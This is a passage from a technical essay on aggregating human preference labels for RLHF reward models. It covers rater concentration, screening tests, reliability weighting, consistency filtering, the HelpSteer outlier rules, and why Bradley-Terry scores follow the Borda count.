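Reversing the prolific raters' choices flips the sign of the first term, so they are decisive as a group when that term is larger in magnitude than the second. The table applies this test to the two datasets, assuming the prolific raters within each dataset supplied equal amounts of data.

| Dataset | Prolific raters | Everyone else | Share of labels for A | Are the prolific raters decisive? |
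|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (5 people, 50%) | 5–0 for A | 90–10 for B | 55% | Yes |
| WebGPT | 3–2 for A | 70–30 for B | 45% | No |
| Anthropic (20 people, 80%) | 20–0 for A | 100–0 for B | 80% | Yes |
| Anthropic | 12–8 for A | 95–5 for B | 49% | No |
| Anthropic | 10–10 | 60–40 for B | 48% | No |

In the third row the 20 are near-dictators, because they get their way however the others vote. In the last row they cancel out, and the other raters, with a fifth of the data, settle the order. The fourth row is close to what we would expect if the 20 voted independently, since 20 coin tosses typically split about 12 to 8. With that split, almost all the other raters would still have to oppose the majority of the 20 to change the outcome.

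A single prolific rater can also be decisive in close cases. Someone with 10 per cent of the labels can overturn any result closer than 60–40 by switching sides, while someone with 1 per cent can overturn only those closer than 51–49.

It is hard to tell from agreement rates how often these situations arose. WebGPT's raters agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time. That could mean that about 84 per cent of raters favoured the same answer on each comparison, in which case the prolific raters and the others usually wanted the same thing and it mattered little how many comparisons each rater labelled. It could equally mean that raters were unanimous on 46 per cent of comparisons and evenly split on the other 54 per cent, where the prolific five would have had great power. Distinguishing these cases requires many raters' labels on the same comparisons, and WebGPT gave all its raters a common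 set of only about 100 tasks.

### InstructGPT's hiring test

OpenAI tested candidates before hiring them as raters for InstructGPT, and agreement with its researchers was a large part of the test. Anthropic did not choose its raters by such agreement. OpenAI's candidates flagged sensitive text, such as toxic, sexual or political material, and ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers compared the results with their own labels. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7. Finally, they named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech. The researchers used this last question in place of hiring by demographic group, which they said they could not legally do.

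The researchers used soft cutoffs of 75 per cent agreement on both flagging and comparisons and 6 out of 7 for the written answers, then made the final choice subjectively. For comparisons, such a cutoff can become a test of values. Suppose 30 of 100 test comparisons are contested, which is close to the 27 per cent rate at which InstructGPT's raters disagreed with each other. A candidate who agrees with the researchers on the other 70 but takes the opposite side on all 30 scores 70 per cent and misses the cutoff without making a mistake, while one who shares the researchers' values but carelessly gets 20 wrong scores 80 per cent and passes.

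A sincere dissenter who makes no mistakes passes as long as they oppose the researchers on no more than 25 of the 30 contested comparisons. Real people do make mistakes, and a candidate with a 10 per cent error rate could expect to fall below the cutoff if they differed on 19.

The effect on the reward model could be large. Suppose 40 per cent of applicants disagree with the researchers on the contested items, everyone errs 10 per cent of the time, and the test removes all the dissenters. The test would then raise the share of labels favouring the researchers' answer on those items from 58 to 90 per cent, and the fitted gap from 0.3 to 2.2. The reward model would treat a divided question as nearly settled, and the labels would contain no evidence of the disagreement.

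Evidence suggests that the actual test did much less than this. OpenAI also hired a separate group of raters from the same vendors. These raters took no screening test and produced no training data, but they preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as often as the screened raters did. They also agreed with one another slightly more often, 77 per cent of the time against 73 per cent, so the test does not seem to have produced an unusually like-minded team.

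This evidence is reassuring for ordinary requests but weak for contested ones. The screened raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time, and people with quite different values can agree when one model is that much better. Raters marked only about 7 per cent of the reward model's training prompts as containing sensitive content, so even strong disagreement about those would barely change the overall average. A better test would compare the two groups' choices on sensitive prompts alone.

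In another experiment, OpenAI divided its raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of raters they had trained on 72.4 per cent of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6 per cent of the time. This small drop suggests that no single group had very distinctive taste. But all five groups came from the raters who had supplied the training data, and they had all passed the screening test, so the experiment can't show what the rejected candidates would have chosen.

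### What developers disclose now

The WebGPT dataset dates from 2021, and the InstructGPT and Anthropic datasets date from 2022. Calculations like the ones above aren't possible for current models because developers have stopped publishing the inputs.

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined the public documentation for OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, up to GPT-5 in August 2025. Chalkidis asked ten questions about each series, including how the company hired and prepared its raters, how many comparisons it collected and whether it filtered them. Only the early GPT, Claude and Llama documents gave detailed answers. After InstructGPT, OpenAI added nothing about how it chose raters. In 2023, Meta reported about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 but did not say how many people made them or who they were. The Gemma and Qwen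 documents contained nothing on hiring.

According to its reports on Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic works with several data work platforms, which engage and manage the workers. The Claude 3 report lists choosing between outputs as one of the workers' tasks, so people were still doing this in 2024. These statements aren't enough to work out anyone's share of the labels. An outside vendor may also apply its own hiring tests, which can change how much influence different raters have before the developer sees a label.

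Chalkidis suggests that companies may be protecting trade secrets, that their reports may now focus on reasoning and other new abilities, or that their methods for collecting human feedback may not have changed enough to be worth describing. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2025) also identified data labour, the work people do to produce and label training data, as an area of sustained opacity across most or all developers.

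In the next edition, companies averaged 40 points out of 100, significantly lower than the year before, according to Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). Part of the fall may reflect a harder test, because the project's page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), says the researchers set stricter standards for several indicators and scored some companies for the first time.

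Academic researchers disclose more, but often omit the details that matter here. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract information about 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology published between 2018 and 2025. Authors stated how they recruited raters for 90.4 per cent of the tasks. They stated how well raters knew the language for only 24 per cent, and whether raters received training for only 18.7 per cent. Reporting improved steadily until about 2022 and more slowly afterwards. Rates across the field may be lower, because the search terms favoured papers that emphasised human labelling.

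### How far AI has replaced human raters

Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model following written instructions does some of the raters' work. Meta reported that models generated most of the training data for Llama 3, and Chalkidis says the same of Qwen 2.5. These claims cover training data in general, including example answers for the model to imitate, and the surveyed documents do not give the share of comparisons that an AI judged. The reports on GPT-5 and Claude 4 do not explain how the companies used human-collected data, or whether they used it in training.

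People still supply many of the labels used to test reward models. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists where recent benchmarks get their labels. WQ-LMArena uses one person's judgment per item, while HREF, SCAN-HPD and HelpSteer3 use majority votes. WPB combines human and AI judgments. As far as public documents show, AI has therefore replaced human raters more in training than in testing.

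An AI judge makes concentration much more severe. A model that labels a million comparisons still counts as one rater, because its biases repeat in every label. If one model supplied half of all comparisons, the effective number of raters would be at most 4, however many people supplied the rest. If it supplied 90 per cent, the number would be at most 1.2. Humans would still have influence, but it would shift to those who trained the judge and wrote its instructions.

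Rubrics, which list criteria for grading an answer, shift influence in a similar way. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preference comparisons as the two dominant forms of training feedback where correctness can't be checked automatically. If a rubric awards five points for accuracy and one for kindness, its writer has directly set the weights that come from averaging over raters in the *Panacea* model. A rubric is easier to inspect than a large set of comparisons if the developer publishes it, but it can leave the trade-off to a single person.

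Human labels are an imperfect standard for judging AI labels. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), raters did not notice that the researchers had swapped their preferences, and reward models trained on the resulting unstable labels showed no visible change in the usual accuracy measures. The AI judges in the study relied on superficial cues instead of checking their earlier choices, and the paper cautions against treating them as a straightforward replacement for people. A developer who switched from 40 unreliable people to one unreliable model would also lose the chance for different raters' errors to cancel out.

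## Filtering and weighting raters by reliability

Random errors cancel out faster if careful raters count for more than careless ones. Some developers therefore estimate how reliable each rater is, then weight the labels accordingly or drop the least reliable raters. Reliability is hard to measure without an answer key.

### Estimating accuracy and labels together

Dawid and Skene proposed a solution in 1979, when they wanted to work out patients' true responses from recorded answers, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) recounts. With two possible labels, a simple version of their method has four steps:

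1. Guess the true label of every item, usually by majority vote.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy, p, as the share of items on which they match the guesses.
3. Choose the labels again by a weighted vote in which accurate raters count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the labels stop changing.

The full method keeps a probability for each label instead of a firm guess. It also replaces each rater's single accuracy figure with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each label for each true label. The matrix can show that a rater often labels hateful posts as offensive but rarely labels offensive posts as hateful.

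If both labels are equally likely beforehand and raters err independently, Bayes' rule gives log(p/(1 − p)) as the best weight in step 3. Each vote for a label multiplies its odds by p/(1 − p), so it adds that weight to the log-odds. *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) gives the general formula for any number of labels and describes it as a weighted voting rule.

*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls the move from majority voting to models of this kind a milestone, and researchers still use Dawid and Skene's version. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies that version to two language models that classified code comments. The study set the starting estimates from 400 human labels, so its measure of "accuracy" rests partly on human judgment and not only on how often the two models agree.

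### When one rater outvotes four

Suppose five raters have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. The first has a weight of 2.20, and the others have 0.41 each, or 1.62 together. The first rater therefore decides every item, even when the other four all disagree with that rater.

If the items have right answers, this is good policy. The weighted vote is right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for a simple majority of the five. When the other four all disagree with the first rater, the first rater still has a 64 per cent chance of being right (odds of 9 to 5.1). Adding a sixth rater with an accuracy of 0.6 would not change this, but adding a seventh would let the weaker raters outvote the first if they all agreed.

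Small errors in the estimates can create or remove a dictator. If the other four raters each have an accuracy of 0.6, the first rater decides every item when their own accuracy is above about 0.835. A first rater who matches the guessed labels on 17 of 20 items gets a weight of 1.73 and decides every item, while one who matches on 16 gets 1.39 and can be outvoted by the other four.

### Dissent counted as error

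Where no right answer exists, step 2 measures agreement with the consensus, so the method treats sincere dissent as inaccuracy. Suppose five equally careful raters each mistakenly click the answer they don't favour 5 per cent of the time. On 70 per cent of items, they all favour the same answer. The other 30 per cent are contested, with three raters favouring one answer and two the other.

| Stage | Weight of each of the three | Weight of each of the two | How often the two's answer becomes the label on contested items |
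|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 1 | 1 | 13% |
| After reweighting once | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.7% |
| After reweighting twice | 3.0 | 0.7 | 0.7% |

With equal votes, the two dissenters occasionally win because one of the other three clicks the wrong answer. The method then estimates their accuracy at 72 per cent and the others' at 94 per cent. After one reweighting, a single member of the larger group outweighs both dissenters, who can no longer change any label, even on the uncontested 70 per cent, where their judgment is as good as anyone's.

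An accuracy below one half produces a negative weight. If dissenters match the consensus only 10 per cent of the time on a narrow topic, their weight there is −2.2, and each of their votes counts for the answer they rejected.

With a confusion matrix, the method can learn to translate when a rater reliably says "hateful" where others say "offensive", but it then uses that rater's labels as evidence of what the others would say. Translation does not help with comparisons shown in random order, because "the left answer" has no fixed meaning from one item to the next.

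The two dissenters also break the assumption of independent errors, because they disagree with the others on the same items. A developer could look for such clusters before reweighting any raters.

### Checking raters against themselves

An expert's labels do not solve the problem, because raters can disagree with the expert over taste too. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a rater who judges carefully with probability η and otherwise guesses. If a share p of the population prefers an answer, and the expert picks it with probability q, the rater agrees with the expert with probability

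1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2).

When the population is evenly split, a rater agrees with the expert half the time, whether or not they are careful. With p = 0.7 and q = 0.9, a rater who is always careful agrees 66 per cent of the time, and one who is careful on 80 per cent of items agrees 63 per cent. Telling such raters apart requires many checks. On three of the four preference datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, even an idealised expert would have to inspect 100 to 500 labels per rater.

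They propose showing each rater some of the same items twice, a test that doesn't depend on the rater's taste. A rater gives the same answer both times with probability 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2, where δ/2 is how often a careful rater gives a different answer the second time. If δ is 0.1, the two raters above repeat their answers 95 and 86 per cent of the time, a gap of 9 points instead of 3.

A self-check cannot separate carelessness from changes of mind, which δ represents. In the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* experiment, people repeated their choice 68 per cent of the time, which makes η(1 − δ) equal to 0.36. They could have been careful on 36 per cent of the comparisons and never changed their minds, or careful on all of them and changed their minds on nearly a third. Either way, a cut-off at 70 per cent would exclude the average participant. People who always choose the longer answer without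 reading it would also pass a self-check.

### Inconsistent raters in PRISM and PluriHarms

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should ask whether raters' answers express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They looked for inconsistency in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 raters scored the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

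They first compared the scores that the same person gave on pairs of similar prompts, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 20 per cent of pairs were inconsistent, compared with 36 per cent in PluriHarms. The PRISM figure is hard to interpret because only 65 of its 136 inconsistent pairs had the same answer, and raters are supposed to score different answers differently.

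Exact repeats are better evidence of a rater's reliability. One PRISM rater scored the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, one rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7 per cent of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points.

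To study the effect on harm labels, Ghafouri and colleagues switched to a different measure. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm, then calculated for each rater and theme

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme ÷ average variance of random sets of that rater's scores.

A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across randomly chosen prompts. The ratio doesn't measure whether raters would give the same prompt the same score twice. A rater who scores five privacy prompts 10, 20, 50, 80 and 90, because some are harmless and others dangerous, can have a high ratio, while one who gives all five a 90 looks perfectly consistent.

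Raters with lower ratios judged more harshly. The more consistent half gave prompts harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half did, and the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency. A filter based on the ratio would therefore remove lenient raters without visibly targeting any demographic group.

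The paper's abstract reports that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label on 18.6 per cent of prompts and shifts average ratings by more than 13 points. The details in the paper support smaller effects. The 13.2 points are the gap between the average ratings of the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

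To set each label, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether the harm score passed 50. Using only the more consistent half of the raters flipped 17 of the 150 labels, or 11.3 per cent, and using only the less consistent half flipped 11. The published 18.6 per cent appears to be the sum of the two, since 28 of 150 is 18.7 per cent, but a developer would apply only one of these filters.

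Some of the 17 would probably have flipped under any filter that removed half the raters. If 52 of 100 people call a prompt harmful, roughly a quarter of randomly chosen halves will have a majority the other way. The paper doesn't report how many would flip if half the raters were removed at random.

### Does a missing preference justify exclusion?

The case for filtering comes from survey research. In 1964 Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions correlated little with their earlier answers, which suggested that many had no opinion and answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish them from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. They would exclude or downweight non-attitudes, but respond to constructed preferences by asking better questions and interpreting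 the answers cautiously.

The argument for filtering is sound when an answer has no preference behind it. Dropping that answer excludes nobody's preference, and keeping it adds noise that shrinks the differences between fitted scores. But this doesn't mean a developer should drop the rater who gave it.

The researchers classified 44 PRISM cases in which someone gave identical answers different scores. They counted as non-attitudes all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and other generic exchanges, 7 of the 8 factual cases, and none of the 18 cases about subjective, value-laden or practical requests. This pattern is partly built in, because the researchers used the content to judge whether a preference was plausible. Taken at face value, it supports removing greetings from preference data, whereas the harm filter removes people's judgments on the topics where preferences are plausible.

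PluriHarms contains some evidence of non-attitudes about harm. When raters scored two prompts that differed in severity, they scored the milder one as more harmful by over 15 points in 7.9 per cent of cases. But a single researcher decided which prompt was milder, and the analysis covered only four pairs of prompts.

The link between leniency and inconsistency has at least three possible explanations, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which apply. Inattentive raters may click at random, which pulls their scores for dangerous prompts down towards 50. Filtering would correct that. Strict raters may score nearly everything in a harmful theme close to 100, which leaves little room for variation, so the link would be partly an artefact of the ratio. Or lenient raters may make finer distinctions between prompts, in which case the filter discards the more discriminating judges.

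Ghafouri and colleagues concede that unstable answers can still be informative. Someone who picks A over B in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference for A, and training on their choices can be defensible. They also leave open whether filtering or weighting improves a reward model. Their most practical proposal is to repeat 5 to 8 per cent of each rater's items, at least 15 to 20 in all, which adds about 5 per cent to the cost. The resulting estimate is still rough, since a rater whose true repeat rate is 80 per cent has about a 9 per cent chance of scoring below 70 per cent on 20 repeats.

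### Dropping low-agreement raters did not help

OpenAI had already tried filtering raters for a reward model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), raters compared summaries of Reddit posts, and the researchers regularly labelled some of the same comparisons to check the raters' work. Agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65 per cent, for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons, to about 85 per cent, for the most proficient on the easiest.

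Filtering the data generally made the reward model less accurate. Leaving out raters with poorer agreement did not help. Labels that raters gave with low confidence were less useful than others, but including them was still better than omitting them.

The log-odds formula may explain this. If agreement measures accuracy, a rater who is right 65 per cent of the time should get a weight of 0.62, compared with 1.73 for one who is right 85 per cent of the time. The weaker rater's label should count about a third as much, but dropping it gives it no weight at all. Most comparisons in the study had only one rater, so removing a rater usually also removed the only judgment on the summaries that rater had compared.

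Stiennon and colleagues found that combining raters improved individual labels. When several people judged the same comparison, the majority of three agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for one rater. The researchers still usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons.

The result does not show that developers can safely keep every rater. The researchers screened applicants partly by agreement with their own judgments, as OpenAI later did for InstructGPT, and fired the lowest performers during the project. The filtering experiment therefore tested removing the weakest of the raters who remained. The paper gives no figures for this experiment, so the size of any effect is unknown.

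### Raters who use the scale differently

Two raters can hold the same view and still give different scores if one uses the whole range from 0 to 100 and the other stays between 40 and 60. Averaging raw scores gives more influence to raters who use extreme numbers. For example, if one rater scores answer A 90 and answer B 10, and two cautious raters each score A 45 and B 55, A wins by 60 to 40 on average even though two of the three raters prefer B.

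A fixed threshold creates a similar problem. A rater whose scores run 15 points low will often score a prompt below 50 even when they consider it as harmful as everyone else does. Differences in scale use could therefore explain part of the 13-point gap in PluriHarms.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this by fitting a line for each rater:

rater's score = α × reward model's score + β.

The slope α captures how far the rater stretches the scale, and the offset β captures how high or low they score overall. A line fitted to a handful of ratings is unreliable, so PEBS pulls each estimate towards the average for all raters, a technique called shrinkage:

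final estimate = ω × rater's own estimate + (1 − ω) × average estimate, with ω = τ²/(τ² + V).

Here τ² is how much raters truly differ, and V is the uncertainty in this rater's own estimate, which falls as they rate more answers. For offsets in PRISM, τ² is about 116 and V is about 552 divided by the number of ratings. A rater with 6 ratings gets ω = 0.56, and one with 144 gets 0.97. If both appear to score 15 points below average, PEBS treats the first as scoring 8 points low and the second as 14.5 points low.

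On 1,394 PRISM raters, the method reduced the typical error in predicting a person's scores by 8.6 per cent compared with using one line for everybody. Separate lines without shrinkage reduced it by 7.0 per cent. Correcting only the offsets reduced it by 7.5 per cent, so most of the gain came from them.

PEBS did not improve predictions of which answer a person would prefer. Accuracy was 68.3 per cent with or without it, because adjusting scores along a line with a positive slope never changes the order of two answers. The method can keep a rater's habit of scoring high or low from being mistaken for a strong opinion, but it cannot recover a person's preference when the shared reward model ranks the two answers in the opposite order.

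It also made predictions worse for 28.1 per cent of raters. Estimates for people with few ratings move furthest towards the average, which is right for most of them but misrepresents anyone who really is unusual. Raj warns that many of these raters may come from under-represented groups, and recommends checking minority raters separately where unusual views matter.

### How public datasets treat outliers

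The chip company NVIDIA has published three widely used preference datasets that discard outlying ratings. For the first, described in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), at least three people scored each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4. If their scores differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated it. The developers kept only the three scores that agreed most, and the labelling company removed the work of raters who consistently had low agreement with others. The developers then dropped about 10 per cent of the samples because the remaining scores still differed by more than 2 points. In all, the final dataset excludes about half of the ratings.

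In the companion dataset, raters compared two answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, again kept the three most similar votes and averaged them. They excluded items on which those three votes differed by more than 2 points, then items whose average rounded to zero. The two exclusions removed about 30 per cent of the comparisons.

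Under this rule, a 3–2 split can look like a consensus. Suppose five people vote 3, 2, 2, −2 and −3. The rule keeps 3, 2 and 2 and records a clear preference of 2 for the second answer, although all five votes average only 0.4. If one person switches from 2 to −2, the rule keeps −2, −2 and −3 and records −2. That rater moves the label by 4 points, compared with 0.8 under a plain average. In the original vote, the two dissenters could have preferred the first answer with any strength without changing the label.

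With only three raters, a strong dissenter can cause a comparison to be dropped from the dataset but can't make their preferred response win. For example, votes of 2, 2 and −2 differ by 4 points, so the filter removes the item.

Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, rose from 0.49 to 0.84 for the comparisons after the developers removed outliers and widely split items, and to 0.88 after they removed the zeros. This is weak evidence that the data improved, because keeping the most similar votes raises agreement whatever the raters think. If five people chose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three would always match, and the rule would produce perfect agreement.

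A reward model built on Llama 3 70B and trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8 per cent on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better answer. The same base model trained on the original HelpSteer scored 66.1 per cent. But HelpSteer2 also had newer answers, different prompts and more raters per item, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering. RewardBench also includes many mathematics and coding questions, where outlying ratings are more likely to be mistakes.

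*HelpSteer2* acknowledged that disagreement can come from individual preferences as well as misunderstanding, and chose the 2-point limit as a compromise. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes the third dataset, recruited more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions but kept the same rule. It excluded items with widely split ratings on the grounds that either the items were "overly subjective" or raters had missed something important. Recruiting so widely does less to broaden the labels if they reflect only the three raters who agree most on each item.

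HelpSteer2 does not identify individual raters, so outsiders can't check whether the discarded ratings were occasional mistakes by everyone or came repeatedly from the same people.

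## Bradley-Terry fitting when raters disagree

Once a developer has decided whose labels to keep, Bradley-Terry fitting turns those labels into a score for each answer. The scores reproduce the vote if there are only two answers. With three or more, the gap between two answers' scores also depends on how each compares with the other answers, and an answer that only a minority of raters like best can get the highest score.

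### Why the scores follow the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when the raters' identities are hidden context, one response gets a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. The Borda score of a response A is the average of p(A, X) over all the other responses X, where p(A, X) is the share of choices between A and X that go to A.

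The theorem makes three assumptions. The developer has unlimited comparisons, so the shares are known exactly. Every pair of responses appears equally often. And each response can take any score, whatever the scores of the others.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Training reaches its minimum when no small change to any one score would lower the loss. For response A, this happens when

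Σ σ(r(A) − r(X)) = Σ p(A, X), summed over all other responses X.

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for A if A is compared once with each other response, and the right side is the average number A actually gets. The model can therefore be wrong about individual pairs, but its errors for each response must sum to zero.

Comparing each response with itself and counting that as half a win adds 1/2 to both sides. The left side becomes f(r(A)), where f(t) = Σ σ(t − r(X)) over all responses X. Since f is the same for every response and increases with t, a response with more wins on the right side must have a higher score, which proves the theorem.

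The mathematician Ernst Zermelo found the balance equation before Bradley and Terry did. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the result to RLHF and showed that it still holds when the developer adds a small penalty on large scores. The penalty is sometimes necessary because the score of a response that never loses would otherwise grow without limit.

### Five raters and three answers

Suppose three raters rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Everyone judges every pair and chooses sincerely.

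| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | −1.24 |

The reward model puts B first, although three of the five raters prefer A to both B and C. Its scores imply that A beats B 42 per cent of the time, which is 18 points too low, and that A beats C 78 per cent of the time, which is 18 points too high, so the two errors cancel.

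B wins because the Borda count measures how many places apart a rater puts two answers. Three raters put A one place above B, which gives A 3 points. The other two put B two places above A, with C in between, which gives B 4 points. If the developer leaves C out of the comparisons, every rater puts A and B one place apart, and A wins 3 points to 2.

Leaving out C also changes who is decisive. With C included, either of the two raters could make A win by switching to the other group's ranking, while none of the three could change the winner by switching. Without C, any one of the three could make B win, and neither of the two could change anything. (Insincere rankings are another matter, which the next section takes up.)

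C can have this effect even if it is absent from some comparisons. Halpern and colleagues state the theorem for responses drawn with any frequencies, where a response's Borda score is its average win rate against a randomly drawn response. If C makes up a share c of the draws, B's Borda score minus A's is 0.5c − 0.1. B therefore wins if C makes up more than 20 per cent of the sampled answers, and A wins if it makes up less. Developers usually sample answers from a language model, so how often that model writes C can decide which group of raters prevails.

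A fourth answer can reverse the result again. Suppose D is a slightly worse version of A, and every rater ranks it just below A. The three raters who prefer A now rank it two places above B, while the other two still rank B two places above A. If all four answers are drawn equally often, A's Borda score is 0.73 and B's is 0.60.

Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues describe a proposal to stop these from distorting the scores. It weights each response by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closest to it, so near-copies split a single weight. The method depends on how the developer measures similarity, and it assumes that raters' preferences change only gradually between similar answers. It might not help here, where everyone can tell B from C. If B and C split half the weight equally, C would still have 25 per cent, enough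 for B to win.

B's victory is not obviously unfair, since nobody ranks B last and two people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over ones with narrower majority support, although critics object that it can reward blandness. It is harder to defend letting the winner depend on how often raters see an answer that nobody ranks first.

### Majority labels give the other result

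The developer could instead keep only the majority label for each pair. A then beats B and C, and B beats C. Because each pair has only one label, a response's Borda score is the share of rivals it beats by majority. Ranking responses by this share is the Copeland rule, which puts A first with two wins, B second with one and C last with none.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, prove that majority labels have this effect in general, and that a Condorcet winner, an answer that beats every other by majority, always gets the highest score. With majority labels, sampling C more often would no longer help B. But the two raters would have no influence over A's place, because the three would decide every pair. The larger group would have the same power with 51 per cent of the raters.

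Xiao and colleagues use a related result to explain why RLHF works well in practice. If exactly one rater judges each pair, one response again gets all of the pair's votes, and the fitted scores rank the Condorcet winner first if the labels contain one. This guarantees only that the reward model follows the labels it receives, which may not match what most raters think.

Suppose each of the three pairs goes to one rater, drawn independently at random from the five. A wins both its comparisons 36 per cent of the time, and B wins both of its 40 per cent of the time. In the remaining 24 per cent, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so all three get equal scores. B, the minority's favourite, therefore comes first slightly more often than A, the majority's favourite. If one random rater ranks all three answers, as InstructGPT's raters did, that rater is a dictator for the prompt, and A comes first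 60 per cent of the time.

A reward model also learns from many similar prompts. If it treats them alike, single labels from different raters again combine into vote shares, and the scores again follow the Borda count.

### The college-aid example

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains an assistant to help high school students with college admissions. It asks its customers which answers they find helpful, including whether they want information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so RLHF trains the assistant to mention the grant less often. This makes the assistant slightly better for most users, but some low-income students don't learn how they could afford college.

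Suppose 80 per cent of the customers have high incomes. The information is worth 10 points to a low-income student and −1 point to everyone else, because it annoys them. Its average value is 1.2 points, but it loses 80 per cent of its comparisons and so scores 1.39 lower than the alternative. Raising its value to 1,000 points for the low-income students would not change the result of any comparison.

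More comparisons of the same kind can't always show which option people value more on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with two populations choosing between A and B, where everyone values A at 0. In the first population, half the people value B at 3 and half at −1, for an average of 1. In the second, half value it at 1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. Both populations split evenly between A and B, so they produce identical data. An algorithm given only the comparisons must give the same answer for both, and will be wrong about at least one.

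The option with the highest average value can lose even when a majority prefers it to each alternative. In another of their examples, 60 per cent of people value A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. B is worth 3 to 90 per cent of people and 1 to the remaining 10 per cent, all of whom value A at 0. Everyone values C at 2. A has the highest average value, at 6 compared with 2.8 for B and 2 for C, and beats each of them by 60 to 40. But B beats C by 90 to 10, which gives B a Borda score of 0.65 compared with 0.60 for A, so the reward model ranks B first.

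Siththaranjan and colleagues confirmed the pattern in a small simulation with responses numbered from 0 to 1. All raters valued each response below 0.8 at its own number. For each response from 0.8 upwards, half the raters valued it at twice its number and the other half at zero, so its average value was still its number. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda count and differed from the average values. Response 1 has the highest average value, but the Borda count ranks it level with response 0.45.

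Ignoring strength of feeling has some advantages. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it could be dangerous to cater to the people with the most extreme preferences. Under the Borda count, someone who hates an answer can do no more than rank it last.

### When pooling does recover average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the fitted scores sometimes rank responses correctly by average utility. For each response, consider how far each rater's valuation departs from the average. These departures must follow the same distribution for every response, and a rater's departure on one response must be independent of their departures on the others. (There is also a technical condition, which normal and uniform distributions satisfy.)

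Suppose A is worth 1 point more than B on average, and raters' valuations of each are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. A wins 64 per cent of the comparisons, and its Bradley-Terry score is 0.57 higher than B's. If the standard deviation doubles to 4, A wins 57 per cent and leads by 0.28. The order is right both times, but the greater disagreement halves the score gap although the difference in average value is unchanged.

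The college-aid example violates the first condition because opinions about the grant information are much more lopsided than opinions about other content. The independence condition will often fail too, since a person who dislikes one answer for its politics will probably dislike similar answers. To check either condition, a developer would need to know how people's valuations vary, and pooled comparisons don't contain that information.

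Collecting more information from each rater can help. If raters scored answers on a numerical scale, averaging the scores would recover average utility, provided a point meant the same thing to everyone. This is doubtful because raters use scales differently. Halpern and colleagues describe work showing that two comparisons per rater can be enough to identify the different types of rater in a population, under some assumptions about how their preferences are structured. The time a rater takes to choose may also indicate how much they care. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how often each user must repeat a comparison before a developer can rank language models by average utility.

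Other responses to the problem include reward models that output a distribution instead of one score, and theorems that bound how much average utility the fitted winner can lose in the worst case. Later sections cover both.

### Consistent raters outweigh hesitant ones

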